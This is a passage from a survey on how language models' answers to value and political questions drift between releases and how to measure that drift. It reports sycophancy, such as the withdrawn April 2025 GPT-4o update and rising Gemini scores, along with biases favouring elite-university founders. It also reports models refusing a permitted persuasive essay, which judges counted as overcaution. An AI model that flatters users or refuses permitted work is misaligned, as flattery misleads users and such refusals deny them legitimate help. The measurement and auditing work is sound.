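A longer study, *Changing Tunes* (Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues, 2026), asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 questions on 12 political topics every week for 36 weeks. The questions came from real changes in regulation. The models' answers generally stayed neutral but drifted slightly to the right, more on some topics than on others. The shifts often coincided with new releases, and the models also hedged more over time.

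The two trends may be connected. Many studies place language models left of centre on political questionnaires. If a model's answers start slightly to the left, more hedging moves the average right, toward the centre, even if the model never takes a right-wing position. Reporting the share of hedged answers separately from the political lean of the rest would show how much of the drift this explains.

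### Comparing one release with the next

In *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. They used dated model names so that each version would stay fixed, and collected 4,000 answers to political and personality questionnaires in several wordings. The newer models were less left-leaning on the political questions, but their personality profiles remained progressive.

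This agrees with the rightward drift in *Changing Tunes*, but the two studies are not entirely independent because both include OpenAI models. The four models come from several generations and differ in size, training data and post-training, so the comparison can't show which of these changed the answers.

Anyone can repeat such a comparison with downloadable models. *The Moving Target* tests three successive generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, 12 checkpoints in all. It uses five tests related to trustworthiness, with three prompt templates per test, for 180 evaluations and 36,000 individual decisions. The measure is the average absolute change in score from one generation to the next.

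Like Vasilyev's measure, it is positive even without any real change. With 200 items per evaluation and a true score of 50%, two independent results would differ by about 4 percentage points on average. The audit therefore compares the observed changes with the differences expected if nothing had changed and the answers were independent. The observed changes were well above this baseline, even when any one test or model family was left out.

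The baseline probably overstates how much an unchanged model's scores would differ, because it treats the two sets of scores as independent. Both generations answered the same items, and an unchanged model tends to repeat its answers. The evidence for change is therefore strong, but the measure doesn't show the direction of the change, and trustworthiness tests are only partly about values.

Facchini's study shows how a preference can persist through an update while its form changes. In September 2025 and again in September and October 2026, Facchini asked language models whether to invest in a startup and how much. The pitch stayed the same except for the founder's name and university. In all 16 runs of the main pitch, across models from five companies, founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua received more money than founders from less prestigious universities.

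DeepSeek's models showed this preference in different ways. DeepSeek-V3.1 funded the elite graduates 7 percentage points more often and gave those it funded about €30,400 more than other funded founders. Its successor, tested a year later, funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,400 more. The elite graduates' average advantage across all founders, funded or not, more than doubled, but the preference would have appeared much weaker in a study that measured only the amounts given to funded founders.

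### Changes under a fixed model name

Developers sometimes offer model names meant to refer to one fixed version. Facchini tested "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14" on the same date in 2025 and 2026, with identical prompts and 5,400 calls each time. The advantage of elite graduates fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested. An advantage for French over White American names fell from 0.30 to zero.

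Taken together, the nine effects in the study changed significantly (p = 0.005). No single change was significant once the analysis corrected for multiple tests and treated the 36 founder names, rather than the individual calls, as the independent units. A third test five weeks after the second found almost the same advantage for elite graduates as before, 0.38. Some preferences therefore probably did change over the year, but the data don't reliably show which ones. In 2025 the software did not store the name of the model that answered, so the saved code is the only evidence of which model it was.

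*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) found that, with reasoning off, the order of the answer options had about half as much effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to moral dilemmas in August 2026 as in June. This effect shrank from −0.176 to −0.091 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the effect of replacing "approve" with "oppose" in the question stayed at −0.273. The estimate of the halving is imprecise, but two larger comparisons showed a similar drop. Anthropic promises in its documentation that the model's weights and configuration stay fixed under this name, though the surrounding software can change.

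For comparison, when Huang repeated identical prompts to Claude models after two to four weeks, the answers agreed 97.5% to 98.8% of the time.

A weaker order effect can change the answer distribution for a question without any change in the model's moral position. Suppose a model approves of an action 40% of the time when "approve" is listed first and 60% when it is listed last, and the next version approves 50% of the time in either order. A study that always lists "approve" first will measure a total variation of 0.10 between the versions, while one that balances the two orders and pools the answers will correctly measure zero.

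The evidence is weaker in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), which used a dated snapshot of GPT-4o to evaluate another AI system. The measured effect averaged 1.18 across eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper concludes that an unannounced model update is the only plausible explanation, but the zeros could also mean that the software had stopped reading the model's replies correctly. The example also doesn't involve value questions.

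Model names without a date offer less protection against change, because a developer can openly point them at a new version. Kaplan describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues (2026) that tested ChatGPT-5 under such a name twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### Why the cause usually stays unknown

Someone outside the company sees only the questions and answers, not what caused a shift. Besides the unannounced technical changes described earlier, the cause could be web pages the chatbot found that day or the questionnaire itself, since the order of its items can affect the answers.

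Comparing a model's answers on its website and through its API can narrow down the cause of a shift. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tested how far Grok 4 endorsed a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. On the website, its scores ranged from 10 to 92 in October 2025, with an average of 33. Two weeks later, they ranged from 70 to 75. The average score through the API was 24.8 both times, so the change was probably in the website's setup and not in the model's weights. Elon Musk had shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts, but xAI published no documentation confirming that this was the cause.

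Other comparisons can isolate other causes, though few studies include more than one or two of them:

| Possible cause | Comparison that helps to isolate it |
|---|---|
| New weights | Test downloaded checkpoints with the same software and settings |
| New system prompt | Ask the same questions through the API, without the company's instructions |
| Routing to another model or configuration | Record the model name returned with each answer, and spread the questions over the day |
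| Web search | Ask with search switched on and off |
| World events | Include questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the news |
| Order of the questions or options | Use several orders in every round |

None of these checks is conclusive. In Facchini's data, the name returned with each answer matched the requested name in every call in 2026, but Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite graduates still rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks. Using a company's programming tool to reach the API can also introduce differences. Huang found that Anthropic's command-line tool by default added a system prompt of almost 18,000 characters and descriptions of 30 tools to each question.

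It also helps to ask a downloaded model the same questions on the same dates. Its weights and instructions can't change, so a shift in its measured answers would point to a fault in the researchers' software or a change in their classifier.

### When the old version is no longer available

Many of these checks require the old version, which is often no longer available. Of the four models Facchini tested in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the company hosting DeepSeek-V3.1 had withdrawn it from the service used in the study. OpenAI plans to shut down the tested version of GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027.

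A model's name can also keep working after the model is retired. Since October 8, 2026, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anyone who repeats an old test under the old name will get answers from a different model, with no error message.

Saved answers are then the only evidence. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) compared archived Grok 3 conversations from February 2026 with Grok 4.3 conversations from July. A scripted user revealed a political identity in small talk and then asked whether abortion should be legal. Grok 3 adapted its answers to both liberal and conservative users, whereas Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives. The average position stayed about the same, so comparing only the averages would not have revealed the change.

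This comparison was possible because the archive contained conversations with different kinds of users. If it had held only answers to a question from an anonymous user, and Grok 3 had since become unavailable, nobody could have found out how the older model treated liberals. Researchers also have to try new wordings, test a second order of the options and collect an extra batch for the noise floor before a model is shut down, when they may not yet know what they will want to compare.

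It is best to compare two versions while both are available. Facchini tested GPT-4.1 and its successor GPT-5.6 on the same day, so a year of other changes can't explain the differences between them. For the Google, Mistral and DeepSeek models, the effect of the new version can't be separated from the effects of other changes during the year.

### How this compares with the training experiments

In both the experiments that followed models through training and the studies of released models, much of the measured change is in how readily a model takes a side. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on WildChat made a model far more neutral about immigration. Among released models, Opus 5 gave more neutral scores for several days, and the models in *Changing Tunes* hedged more over time.

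Both kinds of study also show that the effect of a question's layout can be mistaken for a value. When Liu and colleagues reversed the numbered options, the effect of their political training data usually reversed too. The chatbots in Vasilyev's study gave different scores when the actions were listed in a different order. Sonnet 4.6 became less sensitive to the order of the options without any announced update.

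Kaplan's experiments showed that one set of weights could appear almost unchanged with reasoning on and very different with it off. Huang observed a released model switch between these two conditions. At the low effort setting, Sonnet 4.6 reasoned before 59% of its answers in June and before none in August. A company could therefore expose or conceal a shift in a model's answers by changing how often the model reasons, without retraining it.

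In experiments with one-sided preference data, Bhatia and colleagues moved a model's stance on abortion by more than 80 percentage points, while studies of released models mostly describe small shifts. The studies use different scales, but the gap is too large for that to be the whole explanation. A more likely reason is that the researchers chose extreme data to produce a visible effect, whereas companies have little reason to reverse a popular assistant's position on abortion. The shifts in the same experiments were much smaller with standard preference data.

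The findings conflict more seriously over what has to happen for answers to change. In the training experiments, the researchers changed the weights and kept the rest of the setup largely the same, so training is the natural explanation for a shift in the answers. But released models' answers sometimes shifted with no announced training, and even shifted back within days. We therefore can't infer from the training experiments how stable a deployed assistant will be.

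An experiment could close part of this gap by hosting one model, changing only its system prompt or serving software, and asking the value questions before and after. Leshin and colleagues made technical changes of this kind one at a time, but they tested whether a monitor would detect the changes and did not measure the effect on the model's answers to value questions.

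## Telling which way the answers moved

The update from version A to version B made the model agree more often that employers should favour a country's own people, but a mirror-image update toward disagreement would have produced the same distances. Let C be the mirror image of B, with probabilities (0.10, 0.10, 0.30, 0.30, 0.20).

| | From A to B | From A to C |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of the new version from the old (nats) | 0.105 | 0.105 |
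| Jensen–Shannon divergence (nats) | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Wasserstein distance (steps) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average score | 3.0 to 2.6 | 3.0 to 3.4 |

Reversing the order of the five options turns B into C and leaves A unchanged, because A is symmetrical. Reversing both distributions doesn't affect any of the measures, so each gives the same result from A to B as from A to C. KL, Jensen–Shannon and total variation ignore the order of the options, and the Wasserstein distance counts a step up the scale the same as a step down. KL divergence depends on which version comes first, but this doesn't show which opinion became more common.

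The table shows how stances on immigration changed when Bhatia and colleagues applied three preference optimization methods to the same dataset, UltraFeedback.

| Method | Support | Neutral | Oppose | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| DPO | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.10 | 0.12 |
| SimPO | +0.18 | −0.17 | −0.01 | 0.18 |

PPO and DPO shifted the model's answers by nearly the same total variation distance. Both made the model less neutral, but PPO moved it toward support and DPO mostly toward opposition. On climate change, DPO again raised opposition, by 0.10, while PPO and SimPO raised support by 0.20 and 0.27.

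A measure without a sign can't show whether a problem is getting worse or going away over several releases. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored three generations of Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The average score was 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. The second update undid most of the first, and the difference between the oldest and newest generations was not statistically significant. Without their signs, the two changes are 0.40 and 0.35, which looks like steady movement in one direction.

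### A large distance with the same average

The size of a distance is also a poor guide to how much the change matters. Suppose an update makes version A more consistent without changing its average position, so that it answers with probabilities (0.02, 0.08, 0.80, 0.08, 0.02). The total variation from A is 0.40 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.56 steps. All four measures are larger than for the move from A to B, and the KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences are more than three times as large. But the average score is still 3.0, and the model is equally likely to agree or disagree.

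Post-training often has an effect like this. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions on the Pew economic questions described earlier. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the average total variation distance from the human answers rose from 0.274 to 0.427, so the two versions must be at least 0.15 apart on average.

In all three pairs, the post-trained model was further than the base model from the general public and from each of six groups, including Democrats and Republicans. A simple move to the left would probably have brought a model closer to Democrats. Loss of variety is a better explanation, as the team found that post-trained models' answers were 8 to 14 times more similar to one another, measured by pairs of neighbouring words.

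This kind of change can be harmful, because if millions of people ask an assistant the same question, they will hear a narrower range of views after the update. A change in which side the assistant takes is a separate concern, and a distance alone doesn't show which of the two has occurred.

### Signed differences for each answer

The simplest way to find the direction is to subtract the old probability of each answer from the new one and keep the sign. From A to B, the differences are (+0.10, +0.10, −0.10, −0.10, 0). These differences still give the total variation, and they also work for unordered options and refusals.

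Before averaging signed differences over questions, researchers have to decide which answers belong together, because "yes" to one question about immigration may express the same view as "no" to another. Bhatia and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the stance toward the topic rather than toward the question, so a "yes" to "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" counts as opposing immigration. Averaging divergences doesn't require this decision, which is one reason for their appeal.

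A signed average can also hide how consistent a change is. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) raises this problem for methods in which a language model describes how two other models differ. For example, one update might make a model more cautious on 10% of questions and never less cautious, while another makes it more cautious on 55% and less cautious on 45%. The net difference is 10 points in both cases, even though the first update changes answers in only one direction and the second changes them in both directions almost equally often. Reporting the two shares separately distinguishes these cases.

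With access to log probabilities, one can keep the sign of each token's log-ratio. In the earlier death penalty example, the log-ratio was positive for "oppose" and negative for "support", and these signs show which stance gained.

Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team argues for signed log-ratios in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026). The team compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. The KL divergence at each token looked almost the same whether the base model or the trained one had written the text, but the signed log-ratios differed clearly. Mathematics guarantees part of that difference, because the average log-ratio over the trained model's tokens is a KL divergence and can't be negative, while over the base model's tokens it can't be positive.

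The team's second experiment is more convincing. They let the base model solve competition mathematics problems but replaced some of its tokens with the trained model's choices. When they used the signed log-ratio to decide which tokens to replace, replacing about 10% of them was enough to match the trained model's accuracy. When they used KL divergence, they had to replace clearly more. The experiment was about reasoning, and nobody has shown the same advantage for value questions.

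### The average shift and the Wasserstein distance

On an ordered scale, the change in the average score sums up the direction in one number. It is closely related to the Wasserstein distance. For a scale from 1 to K, the average score equals K minus the sum of the cumulative probabilities F(1) to F(K − 1). Subtracting the old version's average from the new one's therefore gives:

average shift = Σ (F_old(i) − F_new(i)), for i from 1 to K − 1

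This is the formula for the Wasserstein distance without the absolute values. Czolgowski and Iyasele, for instance, add up nine absolute differences for each question on a ten-point scale. Adding the same nine differences with their signs would also have shown them which way the answers moved.

Differences with opposite signs partly cancel, so the average shift is smaller in size than the Wasserstein distance unless all the movement goes the same way. Together, the two numbers give the amount of movement in each direction:

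- steps up the scale = (Wasserstein distance + average shift) / 2
- steps down the scale = (Wasserstein distance − average shift) / 2

| New version | Wasserstein distance from A | Average shift | Steps up | Steps down | Standard deviation of the new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, leaning toward agreement | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| C, leaning toward disagreement | 0.40 | +0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 1.20 |
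| More consistent, with 80% "neither" | 0.56 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Split evenly between the two extremes | 1.20 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.00 |

The standard deviation is also worth reporting. In the last two rows the average shift is zero, but one version's answers have moved toward the middle of the scale and the other's have moved away from it. The first version's standard deviation is therefore lower than A's, which is 1.10, and the second's is higher.

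The average shift also avoids the upward bias of the distances, because chance moves it up as often as down. With 20 answers per batch, the shift between two batches from version A has a standard deviation of 0.35 steps on a single question. The average over 500 independent questions is centered on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.015 steps, while the average Wasserstein distance stays near its noise floor of 0.38. A real shift of 0.05 steps in the same direction on every question would be easy to detect in the average. But if half the questions shifted up by that amount and half shifted down, the shifts would cancel out.

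### Distance from a fixed population

One can measure how far each version is from a fixed reference distribution, such as a country's survey answers, rather than comparing the versions directly. If the newer version is closer, its answers have moved toward the reference, which is a direction people can interpret. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues measured how far nine models' answers were from those of 60 groups of Americans. Their alignment score is 1 minus the normalized Wasserstein distance, so a perfect match scores 1. The table shows four of OpenAI's models from that time, all long outdated.

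| Model | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals | Liberals minus conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.696 | −0.011 |
| text-davinci-001 | 0.707 | 0.716 | 0.715 | +0.008 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.767 | +0.019 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 | +0.038 |

Measured only against moderates, the davinci models move closer and then return to roughly where they started. But their lean toward liberals, shown in the last column, about doubled with each release. text-ada-001 and text-davinci-003 have almost identical scores for moderates, although they lean in opposite directions.

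Two reference groups on opposite sides are therefore much more informative than one in the middle. Liu and colleagues use the same idea in their agreement score for Democrats and Republicans. The values in the last column look small because they can't exceed the normalized distance between the two groups' own answers, which are often similar.

A serious limitation of using a single reference distribution is that two versions can be equally far from it and still far from each other. If the public answered the question about scarce jobs exactly as version A does, B and C would both be 0.40 steps from the public but 0.80 steps from each other.

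In a 2023 study, Durmus and colleagues compared an Anthropic model's answers with survey answers from many countries, using 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance as the similarity. The model was most similar to the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. They report in a footnote that they also varied the amount of reinforcement learning and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. The model's answers could still have changed without bringing it closer to any particular country.

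One of their examples shows a model overshooting the reference. About 31% of Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model chose this answer 0.8% of the time by default, which is 30 points too low, and 73.9% of the time when the prompt asked how someone from Russia would respond, which is 43 points too high. A distance from the Russian answers would be large in both cases, but it would take the signs of the differences to show that the errors were in opposite directions.

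### Human baselines in 2026

*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, Vedanta and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, a related measure based on the square roots of the probabilities. The models matched public opinion fairly well on broad social issues but poorly on religion, especially the views of minorities.

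These distances showed which subject to examine, but not whether the models were too favourable or too hostile toward a religious group. To find the direction, Shankar and colleagues used tests such as pairs of sentences in which only one expresses a stereotype. The models consistently rated negative statements about some communities, including Sunni and Shia Muslims, as more plausible than positive ones.

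Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, separate several differences that a single distance would combine. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini each play 14,000 real participants in the European Social Survey and answer 15 questions about their attitudes. Each model shifted the answers up or down by a different amount, so this difference has a direction. The models also relied too heavily on the descriptions of the participants. The descriptions accounted for 19% of the variation in the human answers, but the variation they produced in the models' answers was equal to 62% of the human variation for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini. An update could correct the shift but not this exaggeration, or the reverse.

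A newer version isn't necessarily closer to people. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) tested three successive 70-billion-parameter Llama releases against human data on a fixed panel of 14 pairs. The results had the same sign as the human ones in 13 pairs for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, but in 10 for the newest release, Llama 3.3. With so few pairs, the ranking could easily be due to chance, but it is still a good reason not to assume that a result for one release holds for the next.

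The reference can also go out of date. Grief-Albert and colleagues note that their Pew answers are from 2019, while the models' training data extend to 2024 or 2025. A model that kept up with public opinion would seem to drift away from such a survey. Replacing the survey between two measurements could change the distance even if the model hadn't changed, so it is better to compare both versions with the old survey and both with the new one.

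### What makes a direction harmful

If B agrees more often than A, we still need a standard from outside the two distributions to judge whether the update was good or bad.

The same change can be an improvement by one standard and a step backward by another. The update that made version A answer "neither" 80% of the time is an improvement if an assistant should stay neutral on political questions. But if an assistant should reflect the variety of public opinion, and the public answers like the original A, the update made things worse. The updated version is 0.56 steps from the public, farther than B at 0.40.

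A better match with people isn't always desirable, either. Santurkar and colleagues give the example of matching racist views, and point out that no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. They therefore describe their question set as a probe and warn against optimizing models to score high on it.

Some developers publish their own standards for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, calls for an objective point of view and discourages sycophancy. By that standard, the rise in sycophancy from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 would be a step in the wrong direction, although the document doesn't apply to Google's models. But a written standard also leaves room for interpretation, and its rules can conflict.

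### Does disagreement show where to look?

A large divergence might point to the questions that most need attention, even though it doesn't show which way the answers moved. The best evidence for this comes from *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). The paper used language models to write more than 300,000 requests that each bring two values into conflict. One asks whether an internet company should charge poorer regions less, which sets social equity against business effectiveness.

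Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI replied to each request. A language model scored every reply from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The measure of disagreement is the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever of the two values divides them more. Like a divergence, it has no direction, because it would stay the same if the models on the two sides swapped scores.

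The team then checked the replies of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Three language models judged each reply, and it failed if most of them rated it as a violation or as not clearly compliant.

| 1,000 requests drawn from | At least one of the five models fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Requests with high disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
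| Requests with high disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The first column of percentages is weak evidence, because more varied replies are more likely to include at least one that breaks a rule. The second column is much stronger evidence. Varied replies should make it less likely that all five fail, yet all five failed 4.6 times as often when the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. They all failed on 9.7% of the requests with the most disagreement and 0.7% of those with the least, a more than 13-fold difference. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to contradictions in the rules. If one rule requires assuming good intentions and another requires avoiding risky information, models may choose differently and all break some rule.

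Someone with time to read 100 requests would find about one on which all five models fail if they chose at random, and about ten if they chose from the most disputed requests. That is a real help, but the other 90 disputed requests would be false alarms by this strict criterion. In one highly disputed case, all five models properly refused to explain how to build a firearm and differed only in whether they suggested other ways to stay safe.

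The method also misses faults that all the models share. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges considered this a violation because the Model Spec tells models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. The models disagreed little, so a search based on disagreement would have missed this case.

The judges are another weakness because they agreed with one another only moderately, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the list of values came from conversations with Claude, that Claude models did much of the scoring, and that gaps in the rules may not be the only cause of the disagreement.

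The study compared different models at one time, not successive versions of the same model. Two versions might disagree because the developer rewrote a rule, and the disagreement would then be a sign that the change worked. The finding makes it plausible that large divergences between versions indicate unclear rules, but to establish this, someone would have to repeat the compliance check on pairs of versions.

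### Should an alarm commit to a direction?

There is a strong argument that a safety measure is defective if it doesn't show direction. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, hold that a sensible alarm has to detect harmful shifts and ignore harmless ones. Their tests detect an increase in a chosen risk, such as the error rate, rather than any difference. They study models given new kinds of data, whereas here the questions stay the same and the model changes, but the argument applies equally well to both, because people will stop paying attention to an alarm that goes off at every harmless update.

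Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, pursue the same goal for models that predict from tables of data. Their method retrains part of the model to contradict its original predictions on new data while still answering a set of labelled examples correctly. If this is unusually easy, the new data are probably a kind the model can't handle. On 14 datasets, the method detected harmful shifts at least as well as existing methods and had the best balance between detecting harmful shifts and ignoring harmless ones.

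The method needs examples with known right answers. For value questions, a developer therefore has to specify in advance what counts as harm. For instance, they could track the share of replies that approve of political violence and raise an alarm only if that share rises.

A test for change in one direction is more sensitive to that change but misses others. Suppose a developer worries in advance that an update will make version A agree more often. A one-sided test of the share of agreeing answers needs about 70 answers from each version to detect the move to B 80% of the time, compared with about 120 for the Jensen–Shannon test described earlier. But the one-sided test would almost never detect the move to C or to the more consistent version, because agreement falls from 30% to 20% in C and to 10% in the more consistent version.

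An undirected alarm can help because developers don't always know what to worry about. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's standard evaluations had generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

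Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, suggest that an open-ended comparison of the two versions could have caught the problem before release. Their own method searches the internals of two models for features that only one of them has. Without being told what to look for, it found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3 8B and one for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B. In a test with artificial data, it found more real differences than earlier versions of the technique, but usually raised more false alarms too. They consider this worthwhile for safety work, where missing a difference is worse than checking one too many.

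A divergence might well not have stopped the GPT-4o update. The update was supposed to change the model's behaviour, so a distance above the noise floor would have surprised nobody. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, which was a warning without a clear direction, but OpenAI released the update anyway because its measurements were positive. A divergence would have been similarly easy to dismiss unless someone had then read the answers.

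The choice of questions may matter even more than the choice of measure. Sycophancy shows when users reveal what they believe or want to hear, and anonymous survey questions include neither. If the questionnaire contained only such questions, both kinds of alarm could have failed to go off.

The two positions concern different decisions, so they can be reconciled. The measures' lack of direction is a defect when they are used to decide whether a company may release a model. A limit of 0.10 on total variation, for example, would block an update that made a model reject political violence more firmly, but allow one that made it approve of violence in 5% of its answers. Tests of specific harms are clearly better for this purpose. The lack of direction is an advantage when the aim is to choose which answers a person should read, because the reader can judge the changes afterwards.

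Someone with time to read the answers to only 40 of the 550 V-PRISM questions could take the 30 on which the versions differ most beyond the noise floor, plus ten at random. The random ten are included because the divergence is zero when both versions have the same fault, as in the vaccine essay.
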